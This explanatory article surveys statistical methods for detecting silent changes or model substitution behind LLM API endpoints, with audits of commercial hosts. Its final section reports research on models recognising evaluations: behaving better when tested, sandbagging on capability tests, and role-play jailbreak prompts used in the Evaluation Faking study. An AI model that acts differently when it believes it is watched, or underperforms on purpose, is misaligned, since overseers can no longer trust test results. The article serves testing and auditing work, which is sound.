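*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a harness that Project VAIL runs against commercial endpoints. Every few hours, it sends 800 requests, repeating each prompt in a fixed set many times, and collects replies a few tokens long. Software then converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar texts. The embeddings for all the prompts make up the endpoint's fingerprint at that time.

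To compare two fingerprints, the harness computes an energy distance for each prompt:

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|.

X and X′ are two random replies from the old output distribution, and Y and Y′ are two from the new one. |X − Y| is the distance between the embeddings of X and Y, and E is the average over random draws. The formula subtracts the spread within each date's replies from the distance between old and new replies. Under mild conditions, the result is zero only if the two distributions match.

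The shop's assistant gave 30 days in 95 of 100 replies one Monday and 14 days in 60 of 100 a week later. If the remaining replies on each date gave the other figure, an old and a new reply differ with probability 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59. Two old replies differ with probability 0.095, and two new ones with probability 0.48. With "30 days" coded as 0 and "14 days" as 1, the energy distance is 2 × 0.59 − 0.095 − 0.48 = 0.605. When there are only two possible replies, this distance always equals twice the square of the shift in probability, which was 0.55 here. A shift of 0.05 would give a distance of only 0.005, so the method needs a lot of data to detect small changes.

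Samples from an unchanged endpoint also differ a little, so the harness uses a permutation test to estimate how large a distance chance alone produces. It pools each prompt's replies from both dates, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and then recomputes the total distance over all prompts. If nothing has changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the real distance should be typical of the shuffled distances. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

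### Evidence that accumulates

A harness that runs every four hours makes about 180 comparisons in a month. At a 5% significance level, it would raise about nine false alarms on an endpoint that never changed. The Bonferroni correction is hard to apply because it requires knowing the number of comparisons in advance, and monitoring has no planned end.

Stability Monitor relies on e-values instead. An e-value is a number, never negative, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds or worse, so a large payout is evidence that the null hypothesis is false. A formula called a calibrator turns a p-value into an e-value. A simple one is

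e = 1/(2√p).

A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, a p-value of 0.25 gives 1, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. The average e-value over all p-values from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, as the definition requires.

Successive e-values can be multiplied, like the payouts of a gambler who stakes all the winnings on the next bet. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row, each converted to an e-value of 5, give a product of 25. If the endpoint is unchanged and each new e-value averages at most 1 whatever the earlier ones were, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. The harness can therefore check the product after every fingerprint and stop at any time.

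Leshin and colleagues don't say which calibrator or threshold they use, and their design raises doubt about whether the e-values can validly be multiplied. The harness compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline until it reports a change. If that baseline is slightly unrepresentative by chance, it skews every later comparison, and the e-values no longer average at most 1 given the earlier ones, as multiplying them requires.

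As a simplified example, suppose each fingerprint is a single number with normally distributed noise, and the endpoint never changes. If the baseline is two standard deviations from the endpoint's true average, the product of e-values from the calibrator above typically passes 20 after about nine comparisons. For roughly 15% of baselines, the product would keep growing, so the long-run false-alarm rate would be at least 15% instead of staying within the 5% limit.

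Leshin and colleagues may combine their e-values in a way that allows for this dependence. For example, averaging e-values is valid at any fixed time however they depend on one another, but two e-values of 5 average to 5, whereas multiplying them would give 25. The harness could also compare separate pairs of fingerprints, the first with the second and the third with the fourth, though it might then miss a slow drift. Or it could collect a much larger baseline, so that noise in the baseline matters less.

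### What Stability Monitor detected

Leshin and colleagues validated the method by running models on their own server, taking a fingerprint every hour, and making one change at a time. They replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model, upgraded a small Qwen2.5 model to Qwen3, swapped the software that runs the model, and stored a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16. The harness reported each change once, at the next fingerprint, and then classified the endpoint as stable relative to the new baseline.

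Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 was harder and took 18 fingerprints, or 18 hours and 14,400 requests. In the example where "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 at temperature 1, this change raises that probability from about 0.81 to 0.86. No single comparison gave strong evidence of such a small shift, but the evidence accumulated across comparisons.

All these changes affected every request, whereas Anthropic's routing error affected only a fraction of them. If a share s of replies comes from a different distribution, the energy distance is s² times what a complete switch would produce. A share of 16% gives about 2.6% of the full distance. In the first weeks of August the share was 0.8%, which gives less than 0.01%, and about six of 800 requests would have reached a faulty server. The validation therefore doesn't show that Stability Monitor would have caught the error early.

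Leshin and colleagues compared live endpoints from companies offering the same open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, showed no change. At DeepInfra, another host, nearly every fingerprint triggered a change event. That pattern fits an endpoint that keeps switching between machines or settings better than one that receives a new model every few hours, and Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such randomness makes it less clear what counts as a change event. Each provider's fingerprints still resembled its own earlier ones more than any competitor's.

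In December 2025 the monitor flagged a change at a provider called Parasail. Parasail's team confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had moved to a different hardware provider. The monitor had correctly detected a change at the endpoint, though nothing suggests that the model's weights had changed.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Sending eight hundred requests every few hours adds up if a tester watches many endpoints. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only 15 requests because the prompts are carefully chosen. The method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token of the reply.

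A model computes a score, called a logit, for each token, and the software turns the logits into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the first token's logit is higher by g, its probability at temperature T is 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)). Suppose an update to the model raises g by 0.01. If the tokens were tied before the update, the first token's probability at T = 1 moves from 0.50 to 0.5025, which is too small a change to notice. At T = 0.01 it moves to 0.73, and at T = 0.001 to more than 0.9999. If g was 1 before the update, the model already picks the first token practically every time at these low temperatures, so a tester could not see the change.

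The theory in the paper makes this precise for small changes to the weights. It describes how easy a change is to detect by a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR² = hᵀJᵀΣJh / T².

The vector h is the direction in which the weights move, the matrix J gives the response of each logit to each weight, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the token drawn. With two tokens, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)v²/T², where p is the first token's probability, v is the rate at which the gap between the two logits changes as the weights move along h, and T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit if the logits are tied, because p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 while T² shrinks. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks far faster than T², and the ratio goes to zero.

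Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version. Let k be the number of tokens that share the highest logit. As T approaches 0, SNR² goes to 0 if k = 1, and to infinity if k is 2 or more, for almost every direction of change. They call this a phase transition. SNR limits how well any test can detect a change. For a small change of size ε, n samples and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the miss rate of the best test approaches the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 1.645 − ε√n × SNR. That probability is 95% when ε√n × SNR is zero and 5% when it reaches about 3.3.

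Rounding produces exact ties that should almost never occur among real numbers, and so does the variation in arithmetic that makes endpoints answer differently at temperature zero.

The harness finds border inputs by sending one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping every prompt that draws more than one distinct first token. When two tokens are evenly tied, all three replies are identical a quarter of the time, so the search finds about three in four of these prompts. The harness then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record which tokens occur. On later dates it sends the prompt three more times.

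In its simplest form, the test reports a change whenever one sample contains a token that the other lacks. Suppose the endpoint is unchanged, k tokens are equally likely, and the harness has a old samples and b new ones. The probability of a false alarm is then at most

k(1 − 1/k)^a + k(1 − 1/k)^b.

For k = 2, a = 50 and b = 3, the first term is negligible and the second is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25, the same as the chance that three coin tosses all match. A test of one prompt would raise a false alarm in about one check in four. Testing five prompts and reporting any mismatch would raise that rate to 76%. Misses are much less of a problem. If the tie breaks completely and one of the two tokens vanishes, the test misses the change only if all 50 old samples happened to be the surviving token.

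Taking ten new samples for each of five prompts would fix this by bringing the bound below 1%, but it would more than triple the cost. For their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no rule with a continuous measure. For each prompt, they computed the total variation distance between the old and new samples, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares, and they averaged it over five prompts. If the old sample split 25 to 25 between two tokens, three new replies give a distance of 0.17 when they split two to one and 0.5 when they all agree. If the endpoint hasn't changed, the average reaches 0.5 only when each of the five prompts gets three identical replies, which happens about once in 1,000 checks. If the ties have broken on all five prompts, so that each always returns the same token, the average is always 0.5. Real ties are less even,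 but averaging still helps.

### Accuracy and coverage

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their TinyChange benchmark makes altered copies of a model by training it a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The changes range from tiny to severe. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered copy gives a larger distance than a comparison with the original. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

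B3IT scored 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. At that budget, the next-best black-box method, a version of Model Equality Testing, scored 0.61, and it took $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the model had changed by only a single step of further training.

An AUC of 0.9 is not enough for a company to leave a change detector running unattended. Hourly checks come to 8,760 a year, so a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about 88 false alarms a year. A harness needs a second rule, such as waiting to see whether the difference persists.

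Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints that serve 78 models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. They found at least one border input on 102 endpoints (78%) and at least five on 69%. They excluded free and expensive endpoints, so the results apply only to lower-priced paid ones. Endpoints that hide a model's reasoning caused trouble because the harness couldn't see the first token. Many reasoning models also lack a temperature setting, which is another obstacle.

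The same model can behave differently on different hosts. An earlier search of 93 endpoints found 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint, but none in nearly 15,000 requests through Amazon Bedrock. A border input for one model is almost useless for another, so after a real change the harness may have to search for new ones. Stability Monitor doesn't need this search because its prompts are fixed.

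From the earlier search, Chauvin and colleagues chose 53 endpoints and checked them once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this criterion. One change matches the provider Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Two other changes, both to DeepSeek-V3-0324 on other providers' endpoints, may reflect a similar redirection that Together AI had announced a few days earlier, but that is a guess.

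### Reading the probabilities directly

Both of these methods estimate probabilities by drawing samples, so they need many replies to detect a small change. If a token's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.49, a tester would need about 39,000 replies from each date to detect the change with 80% power at the 5% level. A tester with grey-box access can read the token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of its probability, directly from the reply. It would fall from −0.693 to −0.713. The value varies a little between identical requests, but if its standard deviation is about as large as the shift, 16 readings from each date are enough.

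Log-probability tracking, the method in the 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. To compare two dates, it averages each token's log-probability over the requests on each date, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and averages these differences over the tokens. It then uses a permutation test to calculate a p-value. If a token is missing from the list in one reply, the method assigns it the lowest log-probability in that reply, since its true value can't be higher.

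On an earlier version of TinyChange with five models, the method scored an AUC of 0.915 and would have cost $0.14 a year, compared with 0.878 and $332 for a multiple-choice algebra benchmark. The 95% intervals for the scores overlap (0.864–0.958 and 0.802–0.944), so the lower cost is better established than the gain in overall accuracy, although the gain is clearer for the smallest changes.

The drawback is that only 164 of the 710 endpoints on OpenRouter that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities. Providers can also restrict access. Within one hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, so one-token requests through OpenRouter stopped working.

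Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers, for more than four months in all. They had no record of real changes to calibrate against, so they flagged a suspected change only when the difference between one day's replies and the next was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. The rate was 2.2 for Fireworks, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might have expected to stay the same.

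### Which alarms were confirmed

Only the provider knows for certain whether an endpoint changed. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some providers about changes they suspected. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

| | Stability Monitor | B3IT | Log-probability tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | Replies | Replies at a temperature near zero | Token probabilities |
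| Requests per check | 800 | 15 | 1 an hour, compared in blocks of 24 |
| Changes reported in the field | Almost constant at one host of Kimi K2, none at another | 8 on 53 endpoints in 23 days | 37 on 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Confirmed by the provider | One, by Parasail | One, in Together AI's changelog | None |

Two confirmed cases show that outside testing can catch real changes, but they are far too few to estimate what share of alarms are false. Because the rules are strict, chance is an unlikely explanation for most of the other alarms, and the counts leave out an unknown number of small changes.

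These methods can miss some kinds of change. They send the same few requests every time, so they might not detect a new filter for medical questions or a router that treats long conversations differently. B3IT and log-probability tracking examine only the first token of each reply, so they could miss a change that makes the model stop sooner without altering how its replies begin. None of the controlled experiments tested an edited system prompt, although the Grok incidents involved such edits. Editing the system prompt changes the input to every request and should shift the output probabilities, but how reliably these methods would detect it is unknown.

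An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. A new graphics card and a new model can both break a tie between tokens, and telling them apart takes other evidence.

### Change and deterioration

A statistical test can show that an endpoint's replies have changed, but customers usually want to know whether they have become worse. These two questions are easily confused, as a dispute from 2023 shows.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The versions were labelled separately, so the change was not silent. Many ChatGPT users already suspected that the service was declining. In one task, the models were told to reason step by step and say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.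 GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four because it had stopped showing its reasoning and usually answered only "No".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed that all 500 numbers in the earlier test were prime. On such a test, a system that can't tell primes from other numbers gets every question right if it always guesses "prime" and every question wrong if it always guesses "not prime". They ran their own test on 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. On an even mix of primes and composites, both versions would have scored near 50%. Even the March version, when it listed possible divisors, mostly didn't carry out the divisions.

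The data show a very large change in behaviour, which the two-sample tests above would have detected at once. But the data don't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability, because neither version had it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires mainly in the long and expensive first phase of training, from its behaviour in response to a given prompt, which cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning can alter. After such an update, users may need slightly different prompts to get the same capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said in a talk that October.

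The same study's coding result is more useful to someone who runs a product. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the June version wrapping its code in formatting marks, which are not valid code. They didn't check whether the code inside the marks was correct, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that the study penalised an attempt to be helpful. A person copying the code from a chat window would hardly notice the marks, but software that passes the whole reply to a compiler would fail nine times in ten.

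To find out whether a change did harm, a tester needs a second set of tests, with known answers and scores that reflect how the customer uses the replies. For yes-or-no questions, the set should include enough cases of each answer that always giving the same one scores badly. The tester also needs results from before the change, since the old version may no longer be available. A harness will have these results if it saves a scored test with each new baseline.

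## Checking an endpoint against a reference model

The methods in the last section compare an endpoint with its own past. They can't reveal that a host has served the wrong model since the first day, because such an endpoint may be stable. A customer who pays for Llama 3.1 70B wants to know whether the replies come from that model, as does a researcher who wants to apply its published test results to the endpoint.

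To check an endpoint, the tester needs a reference, meaning a trusted copy of the model or stored replies from one. If the weights are public, the tester can download and run them. If a reseller offers a closed model, the developer's official endpoint can act as the reference. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint and the reference have the same output distribution on the test prompts.

Hosts can save money by departing from the reference model. Quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits, makes a model cheaper to run, and a smaller model is cheaper still. A host can also depart from the reference by accident.

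### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, draw replies to the same prompts from both sides and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions:

MMD = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

X and X′ are two random replies from the reference, Y and Y′ are two from the endpoint, and the kernel k measures how similar two replies are. If the sources differ, replies from the same source tend to resemble each other more than replies from different sources, and the MMD is positive. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two strings have the same character or token.

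Take the strings "30 days" and "14 days". Each has seven characters, counting the space, and they match at five positions. If the reference always writes the first and the endpoint always writes the second, the MMD is 7 + 7 − 2 × 5 = 4. Now suppose the endpoint writes "14 days" only half the time. Two of its replies then match at six positions on average, as do a reference reply and an endpoint reply, so the MMD is 7 + 6 − 2 × 6 = 1. (For strings of equal length, this is the energy distance that Stability Monitor uses, with mismatched characters in place of distances between embeddings.)

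The Hamming kernel compares replies one position at a time, so it misses differences that appear only in how positions combine. If one model writes AA or BB with equal probability and another writes AB or BA with equal probability, both have an A in each position half the time, and the MMD is zero. A kernel that counts only exact matches between whole replies would detect the difference, but a small sample of long replies may contain no matches.

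In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages. They collected an average of ten replies per prompt from both the endpoint and the reference model. The test's median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a company recognise its own text.

Power varied widely around the median. Commercial endpoints often return plain text instead of tokens, so the tester has to compare characters, which is harder. In that setting, with Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, power was 100% against a 4-bit version, 32% against a watermarked one and 7% against an 8-bit one. That 7% is barely above the 5% false-alarm rate, so the test hardly detected the 8-bit version. It always detected a model from another family, and 75% of the time it detected the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

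### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models, using replies collected in July and August 2024. Because many hosts store weights in 16 bits, the researchers flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both Meta's full-precision weights and the 16-bit version.

They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. They flagged none from Azure, DeepInfra, Together AI or Anyscale. (The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.) *One Token Is Enough* (2026) still cites the figure, but the figure describes endpoints as they were two years ago. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints during the study.

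Together AI had disclosed that it quantized models, yet all four of its endpoints passed the test. The test's low power against 8-bit models may explain this. A pass therefore doesn't show that a host serves the weights unaltered.

The MMD also gives a rough size for each difference. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but that doesn't mean Perplexity swapped the model. Its replies to one prompt were less varied than the reference's, which a changed sampling setting could also cause.

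### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

Model Equality Testing uses several endpoint replies to each prompt. The Rank-based Uniformity Test (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*) needs only one, so the same number of queries covers more prompts. The tester compensates by drawing many replies, typically 100 per prompt, from a copy of the model on local hardware.

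The harness first gives every reply a score. For each token, it ranks the local reference model's whole vocabulary from most to least probable at that point in the text and records the token's rank. The score is the average of the ranks' natural logarithms. If a four-token reply has ranks 1, 1, 4 and 2, the logarithms are 0, 0, 1.39 and 0.69, and the score is 0.52. A high score means the reply contains tokens the reference model would seldom generate.

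The harness then finds where the endpoint's score falls among the reference scores for the same prompt. Suppose the endpoint scores 0.52, and of the 100 reference replies, 62 score lower and six tie. The harness multiplies the number of ties by a random number between 0 and 1. If the random number is 0.5, the percentile is (62 + 0.5 × 6)/100, or 0.65.

One percentile means little. But if the endpoint serves the reference model, the percentiles for many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread. It sorts the n percentiles from smallest to largest, r₁ to rₙ, and computes

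ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

With four prompts, evenly spread percentiles would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the observed percentiles are 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, ω² is about 0.56. Chance produces a value above roughly 0.44 only 5% of the time, so the harness would reject the null hypothesis.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with 100 endpoint replies each, using real users' messages as prompts. They varied the share of replies that came from an altered model from 0 to 100%, measured each test's power at each share, and took the area under the resulting curve. A test that rejected only 5% of the time at every share, matching its false-alarm rate, would score 0.05, and the highest possible score is 1.

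| Alteration | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B in 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B in 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B in 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| The same three in 8 bits | 0.049–0.132 | 0.043–0.158 |
| Hidden system prompt that disables safety rules | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

The rank-based test was also better at detecting a little extra training and complete replacement by another model. It began to detect the extra training within the first pass over 500 examples. Neither test was much use for detecting 8-bit weights. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the MMD test, which used ten prompts here but 25 in its developers' simulations. The last row covers an edited system prompt, which none of the monitoring experiments tried. Both tests usually detect the edit, at least when it is drastic.

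Zhu and colleagues repeated each test many times on live endpoints and counted a rejection rate above 50% as a real deviation. As a control, they ran the same models on a different graphics processor, and the rank-based test rejected in 6–9% of trials. For Llama 3.2 3B, it rejected in 96% of trials at the host Nebius and 99% at the host Novita. For Gemma 2 9B at Nebius, it rejected in 31% of trials, below the threshold.

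The two tests disagreed about Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's endpoint. The MMD test rejected every time, while the rank-based test rejected in 19% of trials. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every later character by one position, so " 30 days" and "30 days" don't match at any position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

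### When only some replies come from another model

A host can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If q is the share of requests that it diverts at random, the endpoint's output distribution is the mixture

(1 − q) × reference + q × alternative.

If an endpoint diverts a fraction q of requests to another model, the total variation distance between its replies and the reference model's is q times what it would be if every request were diverted. Diverting a tenth of the requests therefore leaves a tenth of the difference, and a test that relies on an average needs about a hundred times as many replies to detect it.

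Suppose a score averages 0 for the reference and 1 for the alternative, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the tester knows the reference average precisely. Eight endpoint replies are enough to detect a complete replacement with about 80% power at the 5% level. If the alternative produces only a fraction q = 0.1 of the replies, the endpoint's average is 0.1. The random error in an average of n replies shrinks as 1/√n, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times the data, or about 800 replies. The required sample size therefore grows as 1/q². Zhu and colleagues' analysis of the Cramér–von Mises test implies the same rule, because the test's required sample size is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the distributions.

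Counting replies that the reference rarely gives can take far fewer requests. If the alternative gives a certain kind of reply half the time and the reference never does, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reply in 59 requests when 10% of requests go to the alternative (q = 0.1). At q = 0.01 this takes 598 requests, because the required sample grows as 1/q. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses this idea in a method called IRIS, which asks an endpoint for random numbers or strings. Models produce these with characteristic biases, and IRIS counts the replies that are untypical of the reference. With 30% of requests diverted, average power was 85% on pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart well enough, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases.

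IRIS can also detect differences between providers that offer the same model. When Zhang and colleagues compared such providers, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in quantization and low-level software.

All these calculations assume that the host diverts requests at random, and not by their length or topic.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper check for resellers, called Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting. When a question is obscure enough, models often give a definite number and repeat it each time, even if it's wrong, and different models give different numbers. One probe asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126 °C.

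To build a set of probes, the harness prompts the reference model for questions about obscure numerical facts in 15 fields. It keeps the questions that the model answers the same way three times, including two at a higher temperature, and usually drops any that a small, cheap model answers identically. It then runs the remaining questions through the reference model again to measure how often its answers differ from the stored ones.

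Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from its stored answers on about three of 224 questions. The 99% upper confidence bound on its true rate of differing is about 4.4%. If an endpoint that is claimed to serve this model answers all 224 questions, the harness rejects the claim when at least 16 answers differ from the stored ones. At a rate of 4.4%, that would happen less than 5% of the time.

Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 endpoints, using each in turn as the reference and the others as possible substitutes. The test flagged all 155 substitutions by a model from the same or a lower price tier, the ones that would make economic sense, and raised no false alarms in 16 retests of the references. It missed 13 of the 85 substitutions by a model from a higher tier, since a better model gets many of the same facts right. In September 2026 they built new probe sets for 28 endpoints, including GPT-6 Astra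 and Claude Fable 5.1, again without a false alarm. Auditing GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67, excluding the cost of building the probe set.

Substitution is harder to detect when the host diverts only some requests to another model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the host had to divert 15–34% of requests to a budget model, or 22–55% to a model of the same class, before the method reached 95% power. The method flagged none of nine endpoints that served quantized versions. That may suit customers who only want to rule out a different model, but not those who paid for full precision.

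Fang and colleagues also tested five unaltered models under six combinations of role instructions, temperature and added documents. Their own method raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while Model Equality Testing rejected equality in 29. They count these rejections as false positives because the model was the same. But Model Equality Testing is designed to detect differences in output distribution, and changing the instructions or the temperature does change that distribution. A tester therefore has to decide, before seeing the results, whether to test for a change in the model or a change in its output distribution.

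In an audit of six resale platforms, the method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of which were advertised as serving Claude models. On one platform, 47.9% of the answers from the default tier of Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the stored answers, compared with 4.3% when the reference model answered the same questions again. Across seven platforms that sold this model at two prices, the method flagged the cheaper tier on five and the more expensive tier on one.

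### What a rejection means

A rejection means that, barring a false alarm, the endpoint's replies to these prompts were distributed differently from the reference's on the days of the test. The cause could be a different model, quantization, a hidden system prompt, an ignored temperature setting or a missing space.

The tester can also cause the difference by using a different chat template from the host's. Chat software wraps each user's message in a template that marks who is speaking. According to the 2024 version of *Model Equality Testing*, the standard template for Llama 3.1 inserted the current date. Gao and colleagues could tell from the prompt token counts the endpoints reported that the endpoints were using the older Llama 3 template, so they used it too. By October 2024, Together AI had switched to the dated template. A tester who kept the old one would have been comparing replies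 to two different inputs, and might have wrongly accused the host.

A rejection also doesn't establish intent. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider's ordinary operations can break the link between a name and a model even when the provider believes it is still serving the same model. Fang and colleagues regard a flag as a reason to look further, not as proof of what the provider served or why. They recommend, for instance, repeating the audit with new questions or asking for the provider's logs.

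As in the dispute over GPT-4, replies can differ without being worse. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two sources. Some pairs of sources had a large MMD but were equally inaccurate, because a program can be wrong in many ways.

### Closed models

For a closed model, the only reference an outsider can get is another endpoint, which is enough to check a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports the results of Model Equality Testing on three unofficial resellers, using each model's official endpoint as the reference. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini both differed from the official versions on two sets of test questions. The rank-based test can't be used on closed models because it needs the rank of every token, which requires the weights.

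An official endpoint can also change. Fang and colleagues retested 11 endpoints about six months after storing their answers, and ten were still consistent with those answers. The eleventh, for GLM-5, differed from 16.5% of its stored answers, up from 4.2%. A reseller that faithfully passed requests to that endpoint would look dishonest if checked against the old answers.

Outsiders usually have nothing to check the official endpoint against. If OpenAI quantized GPT-5 for everyone, an honest reseller's replies would still match OpenAI's. Someone with stored replies might notice that the endpoint had changed over time, but couldn't tell whether OpenAI had safety-tested the old version or the new one. Finding out would take a copy of the tested model, which only OpenAI can supply, or a cryptographic proof of which model produced each reply. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system for such proofs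 that needed 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

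## Testing without the system or its provider noticing

The tests described so far rely on the endpoint treating probes like any other request. If it treats them differently, the results show only how it handles tests. Either the model or the provider may recognize a probe. The model receives the text of one conversation, where an exam-style question or an implausible story may reveal the test. The provider has every customer's traffic, including the account, timing and settings of each request, so it can notice that one account sends the same odd sentence every four hours, even if nothing in the sentence looks like a test.

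### When recognition changes a result

Suppose the shop's assistant invents a refund rule in 1% of its replies to requests it classifies as tests, and in 5% of its other replies. It classifies 90% of the probes as tests, but also 5% of customers' requests. The harness then measures an error rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%, while the rate for customers is 4.8%.

Let a be the error rate on requests that the system takes for tests, and b the rate on all others. Let r be the share of probes that it takes for tests, and d the share of customers' requests. If probes and customers' requests are otherwise equally hard,

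customers' error rate − measured error rate = (r − d)(b − a).

The test misleads only if both factors are nonzero. A system that recognises every probe but behaves the same anyway (b = a) gives an accurate result. So does a system that classifies customer requests as tests as often as it does probes (r = d).

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave better than usual because it is being tested, or worse because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

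*Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes in 17 open models. The researchers sent each model 313 forbidden requests, wrapped in a role-play meant to get past its refusals, then repeated the test with various cues that suggested an evaluation. Another model read the written reasoning and recorded whether it mentioned being evaluated. Its judgments were right on 95% of 400 hand-checked samples.

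With no added cues, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned an evaluation in 6% of cases and replied safely in 1%. When the prompt described safety testing and encouraged the model to consider whether this was a test, mentions rose to 55%, but safe replies rose only to 2%. Under the same prompt, Mistral Large mentioned an evaluation in 13% of cases and replied safely in 6%. When Fan and colleagues then added records of the five most recent test exchanges, Mistral mentioned an evaluation in 97% of cases and replied safely in 92%.

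Recognition may not have caused all of Mistral's jump. When the prompt also falsely suggested that no evaluation was taking place, mentions fell to 6% but safe replies fell only to 72%. The records reflected the model's own recent behaviour, so it may have been continuing a pattern of refusals. These models are also old now. Still, the experiment shows that a high recognition rate can occur with almost no change in behaviour, so a tester has to measure the two separately.

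### How researchers measure recognition

Researchers usually show a model a finished conversation and ask whether it came from an evaluation. Needham and colleagues established this method in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the highest AUC for telling tests from ordinary use was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools).

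EvalDetectBench updates the method with 746 transcripts and 12 models. A question that elicits one model's ability can leave another scoring near chance, so Li and colleagues choose up to five questions for each model. AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, the newest one from each company scored highest.

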